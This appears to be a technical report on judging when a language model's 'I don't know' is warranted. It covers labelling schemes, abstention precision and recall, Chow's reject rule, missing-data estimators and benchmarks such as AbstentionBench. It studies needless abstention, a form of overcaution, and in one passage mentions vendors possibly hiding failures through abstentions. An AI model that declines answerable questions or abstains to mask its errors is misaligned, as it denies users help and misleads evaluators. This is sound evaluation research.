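# How to decide which abstentions by a language model were warranted

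## What it means for an abstention to be warranted

Language models usually generate something that reads like an answer even when they have no good grounds for one. An abstention is a response in which the model declines to answer, for instance by saying it does not know. Developers want models to abstain on some questions but not all, because a model that never abstains misleads people whenever it is wrong, and one that always abstains is useless. Researchers have built many tests to measure how close a model comes to this goal. For each test, someone had to decide beforehand which questions the model should decline, and an abstention on one of those questions is warranted.

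Nobody can say what Julius Caesar was thinking about as he fell asleep on his tenth birthday. An archivist could look up in a few minutes who was mayor of Viborg, Denmark, in 1931, but a particular model might name the wrong man if it had to answer.

If the model says "I don't know" to both questions, only its abstention about Viborg is open to dispute. Someone who judges by the question will say the model should have answered, because there was an answer to give, while someone who judges by the model will say it was right to abstain, because it would otherwise have given the user a false name.

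The literature has several names for this distinction. *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, a position paper by Ravikumar (2026), calls cases like the Caesar one environment-level unanswerability, which is a fact about the task, and cases like the Viborg one model-level unanswerability. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, distinguishes "model-agnostic" from "model-specific" unknown knowledge. It treats a piece of knowledge as the set of question-and-answer pairs that express it. Unknown knowledge is model-agnostic if humans have no such pairs, and model-specific if the pairs exist but a given model assigns each correct answer a probability below some threshold.

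*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, provides the most widely used framework in the field. It considers the decision to abstain from the perspectives of the query (can anyone answer it?), the model's knowledge (can this model?) and human values (should it?). For a query x and a candidate response y, a(x) is the degree to which the query can be answered, c(x, y) is the model's confidence in the response, and h is how well the query and response accord with human values. Each runs from 0 to 1. The system abstains outright if any of them is 0 and answers if all are 1. For values in between, the designer chooses a rule for combining them. This report does not cover refusals on grounds of harm, which fall under human values, because they depend on policy rather than knowledge.

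That leaves a and c, where c is a confidence that a system can estimate before it replies. In Wen and colleagues' account of the knowledge perspective, the system should abstain if it has too little confidence in its output or a high probability of error. Scoring depends on the error, because a person marking the reply afterwards wants to know whether the answer would have been wrong, and a model can be confident and wrong.

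### Three states of a question

For a given model, any question is in one of three states:

- The question is answerable and the model would be right.
- The question is answerable and the model would be wrong.
- The question is unanswerable.

In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) sorted questions this way for five fairly small models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters. He drew equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions from the SelfAware benchmark, asked each model every question once, and checked the replies to the answerable ones against the benchmark's accepted answers. The models got between 28% and 42% of the answerable questions right, so most of those questions fell into the state that people disagree about. Stronger models would presumably leave fewer there, but it is hard to imagine them leaving none.

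Wagner also looked for the three states inside the models. He trained simple classifiers separately on the probabilities each model gave the words of its own answer, which are the usual measure of confidence, and on its hidden state, the internal activations at the end of the question. The probabilities helped somewhat in telling right answers from wrong ones, but classifiers trained on them scored only 0.54 to 0.67 at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On average, the models were about as confident on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones they got wrong. Classifiers trained on the hidden state separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 to 0.99.

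That last figure overstates the models' ability, as Wagner points out. SelfAware's unanswerable questions are worded differently from the rest, and a classifier that used only the wording, without any model, reached 0.87. He therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a set of Reddit questions of which about a quarter rest on a false premise. There the wording helped little (0.59), the hidden-state classifiers fell to between 0.69 and 0.73, and confidence scored between 0.50 and 0.58. The gap between the hidden-state classifiers and confidence is smaller on natural questions, but it remains. A system that abstains whenever its confidence is low mostly guards against wrong answers, and it will still answer many questions that nobody should.

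The boundaries between these states are less clear than the list suggests, and researchers disagree about what "unanswerable" covers. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) uses the word only for questions that have no documented, consensus answer and would have none even with more context. It classifies vague questions and questions with false premises separately. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which deals with questions about a given piece of evidence, includes cases where the evidence supports several answers equally well. In multiple-choice tests, whether a question is answerable also depends on the options. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, took questions from Arctic research papers and made a second version of each by replacing the correct option with another wrong one. The second version has no correct option, even though the scientific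 question still has an answer.

The line between questions a model would get right and questions it would get wrong is also blurry. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* describes knowledge that a model produces when a question is phrased one way but not another. A model that knows nothing about a question with four options will still guess the correct one a quarter of the time.

### Three ways to label

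To score abstentions, an evaluator has to reduce the three states to two, "should have answered" and "should have declined". Existing labels differ in which of these includes the disputed state.

A question-based label marks a question as answerable or unanswerable, and it is the same for every model. A model-relative label depends on whether a particular model would have answered correctly. A combined label counts an abstention as warranted if the question is unanswerable or the model would have been wrong.

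| State of the question | Question-based label | Model-relative label | Combined label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable, model would be right | should answer | should answer | should answer |
| Answerable, model would be wrong | should answer | should decline | should decline |
| Unanswerable | should decline | no verdict | should decline |

The model-relative label gives "no verdict" on unanswerable questions because they have no correct answer to compare with the model's. A researcher can leave such questions out. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) used only questions with an answer key in its main tests, and tried ambiguous questions in a separate experiment where the model should always abstain. Or a researcher can count every answer to an unanswerable question as wrong, which makes the model-relative label match the combined one, except sometimes on ambiguous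 questions. If a question has several defensible answers and the key lists only one, a model that happens to give that one will be marked correct on a question it arguably should have declined.

The case for question-based labels is mainly practical, because questions annotated once can be used to score any model, including future ones. Ravikumar argues that benchmarks can already score environment-level cases, such as a question about the current time in a named village when the model has no tool for looking it up. He regards model-level cases as an open problem in benchmark design, and suggests grouping questions by difficulty or subject as a stopgap.

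A question-based label counts an honest "I don't know" as a fault whenever somebody else knows the answer, as with a question about the mayor of Viborg. In the Arctic test, ChatGPT Astra declined well over half of the items that contained the correct option, more than any of the other seven models, and it was the most accurate of the eight when it answered. The scoring counts all of those abstentions as false, including any where the model would otherwise have picked a wrong option.

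Feng and colleagues argue that a model should abstain when its output would be incorrect, because users deal with the text and not with the parameters or the training data. They also consider two other criteria. Under one, a model should abstain when the knowledge is missing from its training data or came from unreliable sources. Under the other, it should abstain when its parameters do not encode the knowledge and it cannot infer it. Developers who train models to abstain often choose incorrect output as the criterion too. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes several groups that built their training sets by checking which questions the model can answer correctly, then taught it to decline the rest.

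Model-relative labels are awkward to use because they can differ between models. Two models may decline the same question in the same words when only one of the abstentions is warranted, and a retrained model needs new labels. Some datasets try to avoid this by picking questions the model cannot have learned to answer. Feng and colleagues assembled questions about elections held in 2023, on which a model trained only on earlier text should always abstain. Researchers can apply this label without running the model, but it still depends on the model's training cutoff, since a model with later training data could answer the questions.

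In practice, the wording of instructions also blurs the criteria. The benchmark *AbstentionBench* (2025) uses a second language model to judge whether a reply counts as an abstention. The judge's prompt describes abstention as desired on questions that have no answer or that nobody can answer directly. A few lines later, it describes a good abstention as one where the assistant recognises that the answer is unknown or is "out of scope of its knowledge". The second description also covers questions that have a known answer the model doesn't know. For example, many models don't know who the mayor of Viborg is.

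### Precision, recall and needless abstention

Three measures do most of the work in this field. Abstention precision is the share of a model's abstentions that were warranted. Abstention recall is the share of questions that called for abstention on which the model did abstain. The rate of needless abstention is the share of questions the model should have answered on which it abstained anyway. All three depend on the label, and it is easiest to see how with letters. Feng and colleagues use A to D for answerable questions. Adding E and F for unanswerable ones gives six counts:

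| State of the question | Model answered | Model abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, model would be right | A | B |
| Answerable, model would be wrong | C | D |
| Unanswerable | E | F |

The formulas follow directly. The model-relative column leaves unanswerable questions out.

| Measure | Question-based label | Model-relative label | Combined label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention precision | F / (B + D + F) | D / (B + D) | (D + F) / (B + D + F) |
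| Abstention recall | F / (E + F) | D / (C + D) | (D + F) / (C + D + E + F) |
| Needless abstention | (B + D) / (A + B + C + D) | B / (A + B) | B / (A + B) |

The denominator of precision contains only abstentions, so a model's wrong answers don't affect its precision. The denominator of recall contains every question that called for abstention, whether or not the model answered it. The denominator of needless abstention contains every question the model should have answered, including, under a question-based label, those it would have got wrong.

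The question-based label counts the abstentions in D as unwarranted, which lowers precision and raises needless abstention, while the combined label counts them as warranted. Precision is therefore never lower under the combined label, since both labels divide by the total number of abstentions. Recall can be higher or lower, because the combined label adds D to the numerator but also adds C to the denominator.

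Precision can also mislead, because a model that abstains at random will, on average, have a precision equal to the share of questions that call for abstention. Under a model-relative label, that share is the model's error rate, so a model that is wrong on 90% of questions would average 90% precision by abstaining at random.

Many researchers look up these formulas in the survey by Wen and colleagues, but its recall matches none of the three columns. The survey's table starts from human labels of whether the model should abstain on each question. Its precision and needless abstention (which it calls the over-conservativeness score) are the question-based versions. In the letters used here, its recall is F / (C + E + F), which differs from the question-based version because the denominator includes C, the wrong answers to questions that people had labelled as answerable.

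They credit the formula to Feng and colleagues, among others, and it works with a model-relative label. If a wrong answer by itself shows that the model should have abstained, no question labelled "should answer" can have a wrong answer, so the extra term is zero and the formula reduces to D / (C + D). With a human label of answerability, the extra term is not zero, and the measure mixes two criteria. A wrong answer to a question labelled "should answer" counts against the model, but abstaining on the same sort of question adds nothing to the numerator.

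If a model scored this way learns to say "I don't know" about Viborg, its recall rises because the denominator shrinks, but its precision falls because the new abstention is on an answerable question. A model that declined every unanswerable question would still fall short of full recall if it answered other questions wrongly. Wilcox and colleagues use this recall formula for their Arctic test and note that it penalises wrong answers in both versions of an item and differs from recall restricted to the items with no correct option.

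### The answer that is missing

A practical reason for using the mixed formula is that we can't count B and D separately from a single run of the model, which is also the central difficulty in judging abstentions. With an answer key and an annotation of which questions are unanswerable, we can count A, C, E and F, as well as the total of B and D, the abstentions on answerable questions. The model would have got the questions in B right and those in D wrong, but its recorded response to both is "I don't know".

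Every question-based formula needs only the total of B and D, as does the recall in *Know Your Limits*. Every model-relative or combined formula needs B and D separately. A single run is therefore not enough to apply the criterion that many people find more sensible for the Viborg question. In statistical terms, this is a missing-data problem, made harder because the model's own abstentions determine which data are missing.

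Some set-ups avoid this problem because the withheld answer still exists and can be graded. Feng and colleagues had each model answer all the questions first, and used those answers as the ground truth for whether it should abstain. Many of the abstention mechanisms they compared determine whether to release an answer the model has already proposed.

When a chat model declines of its own accord, there is no draft answer to grade. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, define knowing as being able to give the correct answer. To tell whether a refusal was needless, they therefore ask the refused questions again, with instructions that no longer allow the model to decline, and grade its answers.

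## What theory says about an answer that was never given

Engineers and statisticians studied machines that decline to answer decades before chat models existed. Their work covers when a machine should decline and how much an evaluator can learn about the answers it withheld.

### Chow's rule

In the 1950s C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked on machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques. Worn or smudged print can make one numeral look like another, so Chow let the machine reject a character instead of naming it. In a 1957 paper, reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), he assigned the largest loss to a misreading, a smaller one to a rejection and the smallest to a correct reading. He showed that the best possible machine uses the voltages it has measured to calculate the expected loss of each possible decision, including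 rejection, and chooses the decision with the smallest expected loss.

If every error carries the same penalty, the rule is short. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and an abstention earns nothing. (Here c is only a penalty, not the confidence in Wen and colleagues' framework.) If the model's answer has a chance p of being right, answering earns p − c(1 − p) points on average. That beats the zero for abstaining when

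p > c / (1 + c)

At c = 1, the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. At c = 9, it should answer only if it has at least a 90% chance of being right. With ordinary accuracy scoring, c = 0, so the model should always answer.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same rule to language models. The evaluator first picks a confidence threshold t, then states it in the prompt and deducts t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. (For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) If the threshold isn't stated, a model that abstains often and one that rarely does can each score higher under some penalty, and there is no way to say which is better.

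Work on classifiers often assigns a penalty of 1 to an error and a smaller penalty to a rejection, which gives the same rule in different units. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes the best strategy as abstaining when the expected risk exceeds the penalty for rejecting, and notes that this penalty is hard to define in some applications. A designer can instead set an acceptable error rate among the answers and have the system answer as many questions as that allows. The rule doesn't require precise probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection penalty of 0.2, where a classifier needs to know only whether its chance of being right is above 80%, not whether it is 88% or 96%.

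### Warranted beforehand, unwarranted in hindsight

Under Chow's rule, an abstention is warranted if the chance of a right answer was too low, even if the model would have happened to answer correctly. A model-relative label based on one forced answer depends only on whether that answer was right. The label can therefore differ from the rule's verdict even when the model behaves perfectly.

Suppose c = 1 and a model has a 40% chance of being right on each of 100 questions. Answering would lose 0.2 points per question on average, so the model should decline them all. If an evaluator then forces it to answer every question, about 40 answers will be right. Labels based on those answers would mark about 40 of the abstentions as unwarranted, so the ideal policy would have an abstention precision of about 60%. Its rate of needless abstention would be 100%, because it declined every question it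 would have got right.

Higher penalties make this worse. At c = 9, a model that declines questions it has an 85% chance of answering correctly is following the rule, yet its precision in hindsight will be about 15%. The expected precision of a model that follows the rule exactly can be anywhere between 1/(1 + c) and 100%, depending on the questions it is asked. Precision is therefore a poor measure of the quality of a model's decisions unless we also know the penalty and how hard the questions were.

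Hindsight labels are still informative over many abstentions, because the share of forced answers that are wrong estimates the model's average chance of being wrong. If precision at c = 1 is clearly below 50%, the model would have gained points by answering everything it declined. But precision above 50% doesn't show that every abstention was warranted. Suppose a model declines 40 questions, with a 90% chance of being right on 20 of them and a 5% chance on the rest. About 19 of its forced answers would be right, for a precision of 52.5%, yet by Chow's rule it should have answered the first 20 questions.

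The meaning of "chance" also matters. For Chow's machine, the uncertainty came from the print, since more than one numeral could produce the same set of voltages. The question of who was mayor of Viborg in 1931 has one answer, so the uncertainty has to come from the model. "Chance" could then mean expected accuracy, the share of the model's sampled answers that are correct, which evaluators estimate by drawing many answers. It could also mean how often the model is right across questions on which it has equally strong evidence.

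A model's expected accuracy on one question can differ a lot from its accuracy across questions with similarly strong evidence. A model that runs without randomness might give the same wrong name every time, so its expected accuracy on that question is 0. It might still be right on 40% of such questions overall, which would make 40% the most sensible estimate before it answers. Chow's rule uses the evidence available before the decision, so the relevant figure is 40%.

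### What a single run can establish

Without a forced answer or a probability, an evaluator has only the record of one run. Suppose a model is asked 100 answerable questions, answers 45 correctly and 15 incorrectly, and declines 40. In the previous section's notation, A is 45, C is 15, and B and D add up to 40.

Without the option to abstain, the model's accuracy would have been 45% if it got all 40 declined questions wrong and 85% if it got them all right. Abstention precision could be anything from 0 to 100%. Recall, D / (C + D), can be at most 40/55, or 73%, because the model gave 15 wrong answers.

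A quantity is partially identified when the data are compatible with more than one value of it, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). The textbook traces worst-case bounds on such quantities to Cochran's 1953 work on surveys with missing responses. Cochran dropped the idea because the bounds were often very wide, and Manski later developed it for economics. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that for an average such as accuracy, the width of the bounds equals the share of outcomes that are missing, so the bounds here are 40 percentage points wide. A larger test would not narrow them if the model kept declining at the same rate.

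Assumptions narrow the bounds on accuracy for the declined questions. An evaluator might assume that the model would be no more accurate on those questions than on the ones it answered, where its accuracy was 75%. If the questions have four options, the evaluator might also assume that the model would do at least as well as random guessing, which gets 25% right.

| Assumption about the 40 declined questions | Accuracy if forced to answer | Abstention precision | Abstention recall |
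|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% to 85% | 0 to 100% | 0 to 73% |
| At most 75% right | 45% to 75% | 25% to 100% | 40% to 73% |
| At least 25% right | 55% to 85% | 0 to 75% | 0 to 67% |
| Between 25% and 75% right | 55% to 75% | 25% to 75% | 40% to 67% |
| Exactly 75% right | 75% | 25% | 40% |

The last row gives single numbers, but only by assuming that the model's abstentions are unrelated to how hard it finds the questions. If that were true, there would be little point in letting it abstain. The other assumptions are weaker but can still fail. For example, a model can do worse than guessing on questions built around a common misconception.

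### Treating abstentions as missing data

Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, give conditions under which an evaluator can get a single estimate without assuming that abstentions are unrelated to difficulty. They imagine a customer choosing between two image-recognition services, each with a free version that sometimes abstains and a paid version that never does. The customer can test only the free versions but wants to know which paid version is better.

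In their set-up, a classifier has a base part that makes a prediction for every input X, and an abstention mechanism that withholds the prediction with probability π(X). R is 1 if the classifier abstains and 0 if it answers. S is the score the prediction would get if released, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The counterfactual score is the expected value of S over all inputs, which is how well the classifier would do if it could not abstain. When S is accuracy, this is the "accuracy if forced to answer" in the table above.

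The evaluator sees S only when the classifier answers, and needs two conditions to fill in the rest:

- **Missing at random:** for any given input, S is independent of R.
- **Positivity:** for some ε above zero, π(X) is at most 1 − ε on every input, so the classifier always has some chance of answering.

Despite its name, the missing-at-random condition allows a classifier to abstain mostly on hard inputs, as long as the input accounts for the difference in accuracy between the cases it answers and those it doesn't. Choe and colleagues prove that the condition holds whenever the test data are independent of the data used to train the classifier. Given the input, the prediction is fixed, so the score depends only on the true label, which the classifier does not have when it decides whether to abstain.

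Positivity is harder to satisfy. If a classifier always abstains on some kind of input, the evaluator never sees an answer to it. The record would look the same whether the classifier was perfect or hopeless on those inputs, so the evaluator can only put bounds on its accuracy. A confidence threshold breaks positivity because it is deterministic. The optimal rule for a fixed abstention penalty in Chow's 1957 paper is also deterministic, so we can't recover its hidden answers from its behaviour. But *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) shows that when the share of abstentions is capped, the best classifier may have to abstain at random on some inputs.

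When both conditions hold, the evaluator can learn the hidden scores from the visible ones. One way is to fit a model that predicts the score from the input, using only answered inputs, and apply it to all of them. Choe and colleagues call this the plug-in estimator. Another is to weight each visible score by how rarely the classifier answers inputs of that kind, so that an answer to a kind of question it answers one time in four counts four times. Their doubly robust estimator combines the two by averaging this quantity over all inputs:

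predicted score + (1 − R) / (1 − estimated π) × (S − predicted score)

The second term is zero for a declined input, so S isn't needed. Suppose the fitted model predicts 70% accuracy on some kind of question when the true accuracy is 50%, and the classifier answers one such question in four. A declined question contributes 0.7, a right answer contributes 0.7 + 4 × 0.3 = 1.9, and a wrong one contributes 0.7 − 4 × 0.7 = −2.1. Over many questions these average 0.5, the true accuracy. The estimator's bias depends on the product of the errors in the predicted score and in π, so a good estimate of one can make up for a poor estimate of the other.

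#### The experiments

Choe and colleagues first tested this on 2,000 simulated points in a square. Each point was labelled by which side of a diagonal it fell on, with 15% label noise. They compared two classifiers that abstained near their own decision boundaries. The classifiers' true counterfactual accuracies were 86% and 74%, but on the points they answered they scored 86% and 81%, a gap of 5 percentage points instead of 12.

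The researchers repeated the simulation 1,000 times and counted how often a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the classifiers missed the true value. If the method is sound, the interval should miss 5% of the time.

| How the two unknown functions were fitted | Plug-in | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Random forest | 64% | 14% | 5% |
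| Super learner (a combination of several methods) | 91% | 3% | 5% |

With the super learner, the doubly robust intervals were half as wide as those from weighting. The row for linear models shows the limits of the method. No linear model can describe the abstention pattern or the scores of a classifier that abstains in a band around its boundary, so both estimates were wrong and neither could correct the other.

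They then compared image classifiers on 5,000 test images from CIFAR-100, a standard set of photographs in 100 categories. They had the hidden predictions, so they could check the results. They scored predictions with the Brier score, which also accounts for the predicted probabilities.

In one comparison, the two classifiers had the same base but randomised their abstentions differently, so the true difference was 0. The interval, from −0.014 to 0.008, contained it. In another, the bases differed and the true difference was about −0.029. The interval, from −0.051 to −0.028, correctly excluded 0, though it only just contained the true value.

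A third pair of classifiers also shared a base, but abstained deterministically below confidence thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5, which violates positivity. The interval, −0.005 to 0.018, still contained the true difference of 0. Choe and colleagues attribute this to luck, since the two classifiers abstained on similar images and their hidden scores on those images happened to be close. I would not take this as evidence that positivity is unnecessary.

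### A score that counts hidden errors in a classifier's favour

*Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015) proposes a measure called classification quality, which goes up when the withheld answers are bad, whereas the counterfactual score goes up when they are good. Classification quality is the share of inputs on which the system either answered correctly or abstained when it would have been wrong, which is (A + D) / (A + B + C + D) in the letters used earlier. The paper treats the abstention mechanism as a classifier that separates right predictions from wrong ones, and classification quality is that classifier's accuracy. The measure assumes that the evaluator can see the hidden predictions.

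Classification quality works well for tuning an abstention rule on top of one fixed classifier. The classifier's total number of errors, C + D, is the same under every rule. Since A + D equals (A − C) + (C + D), classification quality ranks the rules exactly as Chow's score does at c = 1. It can misrank different classifiers, because the one that makes more errors gets a larger C + D.

Choe and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers and 100 inputs, half of them easy. Both classifiers get every easy input right and decline 40 of the 50 hard ones. The stronger classifier is right on 80% of hard inputs and the weaker one on 60%.

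| | Stronger classifier | Weaker classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Answered, right (A) | 58 | 56 |
| Declined, would be right (B) | 32 | 24 |
| Answered, wrong (C) | 2 | 4 |
| Declined, would be wrong (D) | 8 | 16 |
| Counterfactual score | 90% | 80% |
| Classification quality | 66% | 72% |

The stronger classifier also has the higher Chow's score at c = 1, with 56 points to the weaker one's 52. The weaker one scores higher on classification quality only because it has 20 underlying errors, while the stronger one has 10. By Chow's rule at that penalty, both should have answered all the hard inputs.

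Choe and colleagues say the choice between the counterfactual score and classification quality depends on the use case. The quality of the hidden predictions matters to someone who may need them later, while applying a model-relative label requires counting the hidden errors. The estimation problem is the same either way, because the two measures always add up to the share of inputs declined plus twice the share answered correctly, and the evaluator can observe both shares. An estimate of the counterfactual score therefore also gives estimates of classification quality and abstention precision.

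### When the same reasoning produces the answer and the abstention

The proof that scores are missing at random assumes that the base classifier's prediction is a fixed function of the input, and that chance affects only whether the classifier releases it, through a random draw independent of everything else. But a language model that reasons before it replies samples a chain of reasoning, which affects both the answer and the decision to give one. If a poor chain makes both a wrong answer and an abstention more likely, S and R are related even for a single question, and the proof no longer applies.

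The resulting error can be large. Suppose a model recalls the fact needed to answer a question in half of its runs, and answers correctly in those runs. In the other half it recalls nothing, and it declines four times out of five and otherwise guesses, with a 10% chance of being right. Out of 100 runs, it answers from memory in 50, guesses in 10 and declines in 40.

The evaluator sees 60 answers, of which 51 are right, or 85%. Positivity holds, because the model answers this question more often than not. If the withheld answers were missing at random, they would also be right 85% of the time, and abstention precision would be 15%. But all 40 abstentions come from runs in which the model recalled nothing, so about 4 of the withheld answers would have been right, and precision is about 90%. More runs would reduce the uncertainty around the 15% estimate without correcting it.

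An evaluator could instead define the missing answer as whatever a fresh run would produce if the model had to answer. A fresh run recalls the fact half the time and is right in 55% of cases, so under this definition the precision of the same 40 abstentions is 45%. A fresh answer is independent of the earlier abstention, so the missing-at-random condition holds. But the visible answers no longer represent fresh ones, because they come disproportionately from runs that recalled the fact. This violates the assumption statisticians call consistency, which holds in Choe and colleagues' set-up because each input has one fixed prediction.

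An evaluator who can read the model's reasoning can take it into account along with the question. In the example, the evaluator can then learn from the 10 guesses how accurate the model is when it recalls nothing, and the estimate is correct. But positivity must then hold for every kind of reasoning, and a model that ends its reasoning by writing that it can't recall the name will almost always abstain.

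Another difficulty arises even without sampling. A test usually contains each question once, so the estimator has to rely on similar questions. It may barely distinguish between two questions about mayors of Danish towns, but the model may know one mayor and decline to name the other. The estimator would then overestimate the model's knowledge of the second. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) suggests that this problem is realistic. The study recorded models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, asked the same questions again with the option to abstain, and treated confidence and question difficulty as separate influences on abstention. If confidence matters beyond difficulty, as the title implies, an estimator based only on question difficulty will miss part of what drives the abstentions.

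Evidence on how much abstention varies between runs is mixed. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reran a test with an "Unknown" option three times, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite persistently chose that option on 70.6% of the items. For items like those, positivity, the assumption that the model has some chance of answering, looks doubtful. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, ran Gemini 3 Flash twice at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness. The result changed on 8.0% of the tasks that called for abstaining and 2.4% of those that called for acting.

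Neither result tests whether answers are missing at random. *BARREL* (2025), which trains reasoning models to abstain, comes close. It samples four responses to each question and counts how often the original model switches between right and wrong answers, and how often the trained model switches between answering and abstaining. A test of the condition would need to observe both kinds of switching in the same model. For each question, the evaluator would have to check whether drafts that precede an abstention are wrong more often than drafts that precede an answer.

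Choe and colleagues propose an audit rule that avoids much of this by requiring vendors to reveal the withheld prediction in an agreed share of the cases where their system abstains. They worry that vendors could otherwise hide failures by abstaining, and cite a US investigation that found 16 incidents in which Tesla's Autopilot handed control back to the driver in the last seconds before a crash.

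If withheld drafts are revealed at random, independently of the model's reasoning, they are a fair sample of all the withheld drafts, and the evaluator can count how many are wrong. A sample of 100 would give abstention precision to within about ten percentage points. If a model declines without writing a draft, the evaluator still has to prompt it again for an answer, as Pan and colleagues did.

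## Labels attached to the question

With question-based labels, one run is enough to score a model. The scores are only as good as the decisions behind the labels, and those decisions depend on how people write or collect the questions.

### Where unanswerable questions come from

An early method was to write questions that a given passage does not answer. SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test that Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang released in 2018, mixes answerable questions about a paragraph with unanswerable ones that resemble them. One paragraph lists yearly events at the University of Chicago, including a scavenger hunt every May and a winter festival every January. One unanswerable question is what the university holds every February, because the paragraph mentions no February event. The label depends on both the question and the passage. The university may well hold something in February,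 but a model told to use only the passage should still decline to answer.

SelfAware and Known Unknown Questions (KUQ), both from 2023, mix questions that nobody can answer with ordinary factual ones. A typical KUQ question is which country will host the 2050 Olympics. The labels don't depend on a passage, but the two groups of questions can differ in ways other than answerability, which let Wagner predict SelfAware's labels from the wording alone.

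A third method starts with a solvable problem and breaks it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, used a set of maths problems called SUM, whose creators altered competition problems in five ways:

- deleting key information
- making key information ambiguous
- adding unrealistic conditions
- introducing unrelated objects
- deleting the question itself

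Liu and colleagues gave five open reasoning models altered problems, one of which asks for [(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)] without defining the operation ⊗. They told the models to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. The weakest model abstained on 17% of the altered problems and the strongest, Qwen3-14B, on 54%.

Qwen3-14B was also asked for a reason, which was compared with a reference explanation. It gave a correct reason on 48% of the altered problems, slightly fewer than it declined. Checking the reason is useful because a model may decline a broken competition problem only for looking hard, and the label alone would count that abstention as warranted.

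Some questions with false premises are written for a dataset, and others are collected. CoCoNot, a set of requests that a model should not simply comply with, includes the question of when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*. Another set, QAQA, contains questions with doubtful assumptions, such as "when is game of thrones coming to netflix?" In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, a benchmark of household robots, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had annotators watch videos of rooms and write questions the robot could not answer, such as what material the teddy bear on the bed is made of when there is no teddy bear.

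### AbstentionBench

The broadest collection of such questions is *AbstentionBench*, which researchers at Meta assembled from 20 datasets. They searched for papers on abstention and uncertainty, shortlisted 82 datasets and kept 17 in which a model should decline at least some of the questions. They made the other three by removing context from problems in GSM8K, GPQA and MMLU, which are standard maths and science tests, and included the original problems too.

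Every question has a yes-or-no label called "should abstain". The Meta team wrote a rule for each dataset to turn its existing annotations into that label. In BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, a question calls for abstention if its context is missing or ambiguous. In MoralChoice, it does so if the moral choice is unclear. The team then grouped the datasets into six scenarios:

| Scenario | Why the model should abstain | Example dataset |
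|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | There is no documented, agreed answer, and more detail would not help | BIG-Bench Known Unknowns |
| False premise | The question assumes something false | FalseQA |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training | FreshQA |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal viewpoint or experience | MoralChoice |
| Underspecified context | The accompanying text lacks a necessary detail | SQuAD 2.0 |
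| Underspecified intent | The question doesn't make clear what the user wants | SituatedQA |

They left out some material after inspecting it, including a version of Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. That version marked questions as unanswerable if the accompanying passage lacked the answer, but many were answerable without the passage.

#### The judge

A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, classifies each reply as an abstention or not. The definition of abstention covers much more than declining to answer. It includes replies that answer each reading of an ambiguous question. It also includes approximate answers to questions whose answers change over time, if the reply mentions the answering model's training cutoff.

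To test the judge, the Meta team labelled 300 replies by hand, using half to develop the judge and half to measure it. The judge agreed with the human labels on 88% of the second half. It found 83% of the abstentions, and 86% of the replies it called abstentions were abstentions (its precision). GPT-4o had similar overall accuracy as a judge, but it found fewer abstentions (77%) with higher precision (96%). If a judge misses 17% of abstentions of every kind, a model that declines every question it should will have a measured recall of 83%.

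The judge's input also includes the question's "should abstain" label. The prompt contains a warning that the label may be noisy and an instruction to rely mostly on the question and the reference answers. If the judge gave the label any weight, it would tend to find more abstentions where they were warranted and fewer where they were not, which would raise both recall and precision. Rerunning the judge without the label would measure this effect.

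#### Why it leads with recall

*AbstentionBench* reports recall as its main measure because precision was close to 100% for most models on most datasets. A later run casts doubt on that reason. The maintainers of Inspect Evals, an open library of AI tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran their version of *AbstentionBench* on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with at most 100 questions per dataset and the same model as judge. Recall was 66%, the same as the average in the original paper, but precision was only 54%.

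If half of the questions in that subset called for abstention, a precision of 54% would mean that the model also abstained on about 56% of the questions it should have answered, so it would barely be distinguishing between the two kinds of question. Recall alone can't show whether a model distinguishes between them, because a model that declined every question would have a recall of 100%. The original paper plots precision by dataset, while the rerun gives a single overall figure, so the two aren't directly comparable, and the library's documentation doesn't explain the gap.

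#### Results

The Meta team tested 20 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Qwen 2.5 32B, a mid-sized open model, had the highest average recall at 71%, followed by GPT-4o at 69%. Most models had almost perfect recall on BIG-Bench Known Unknowns, but recall fell to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with the patient's details removed. Model size made little difference. The three Llama 3.1 Instruct models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, averaged 66%, 64% and 68%.

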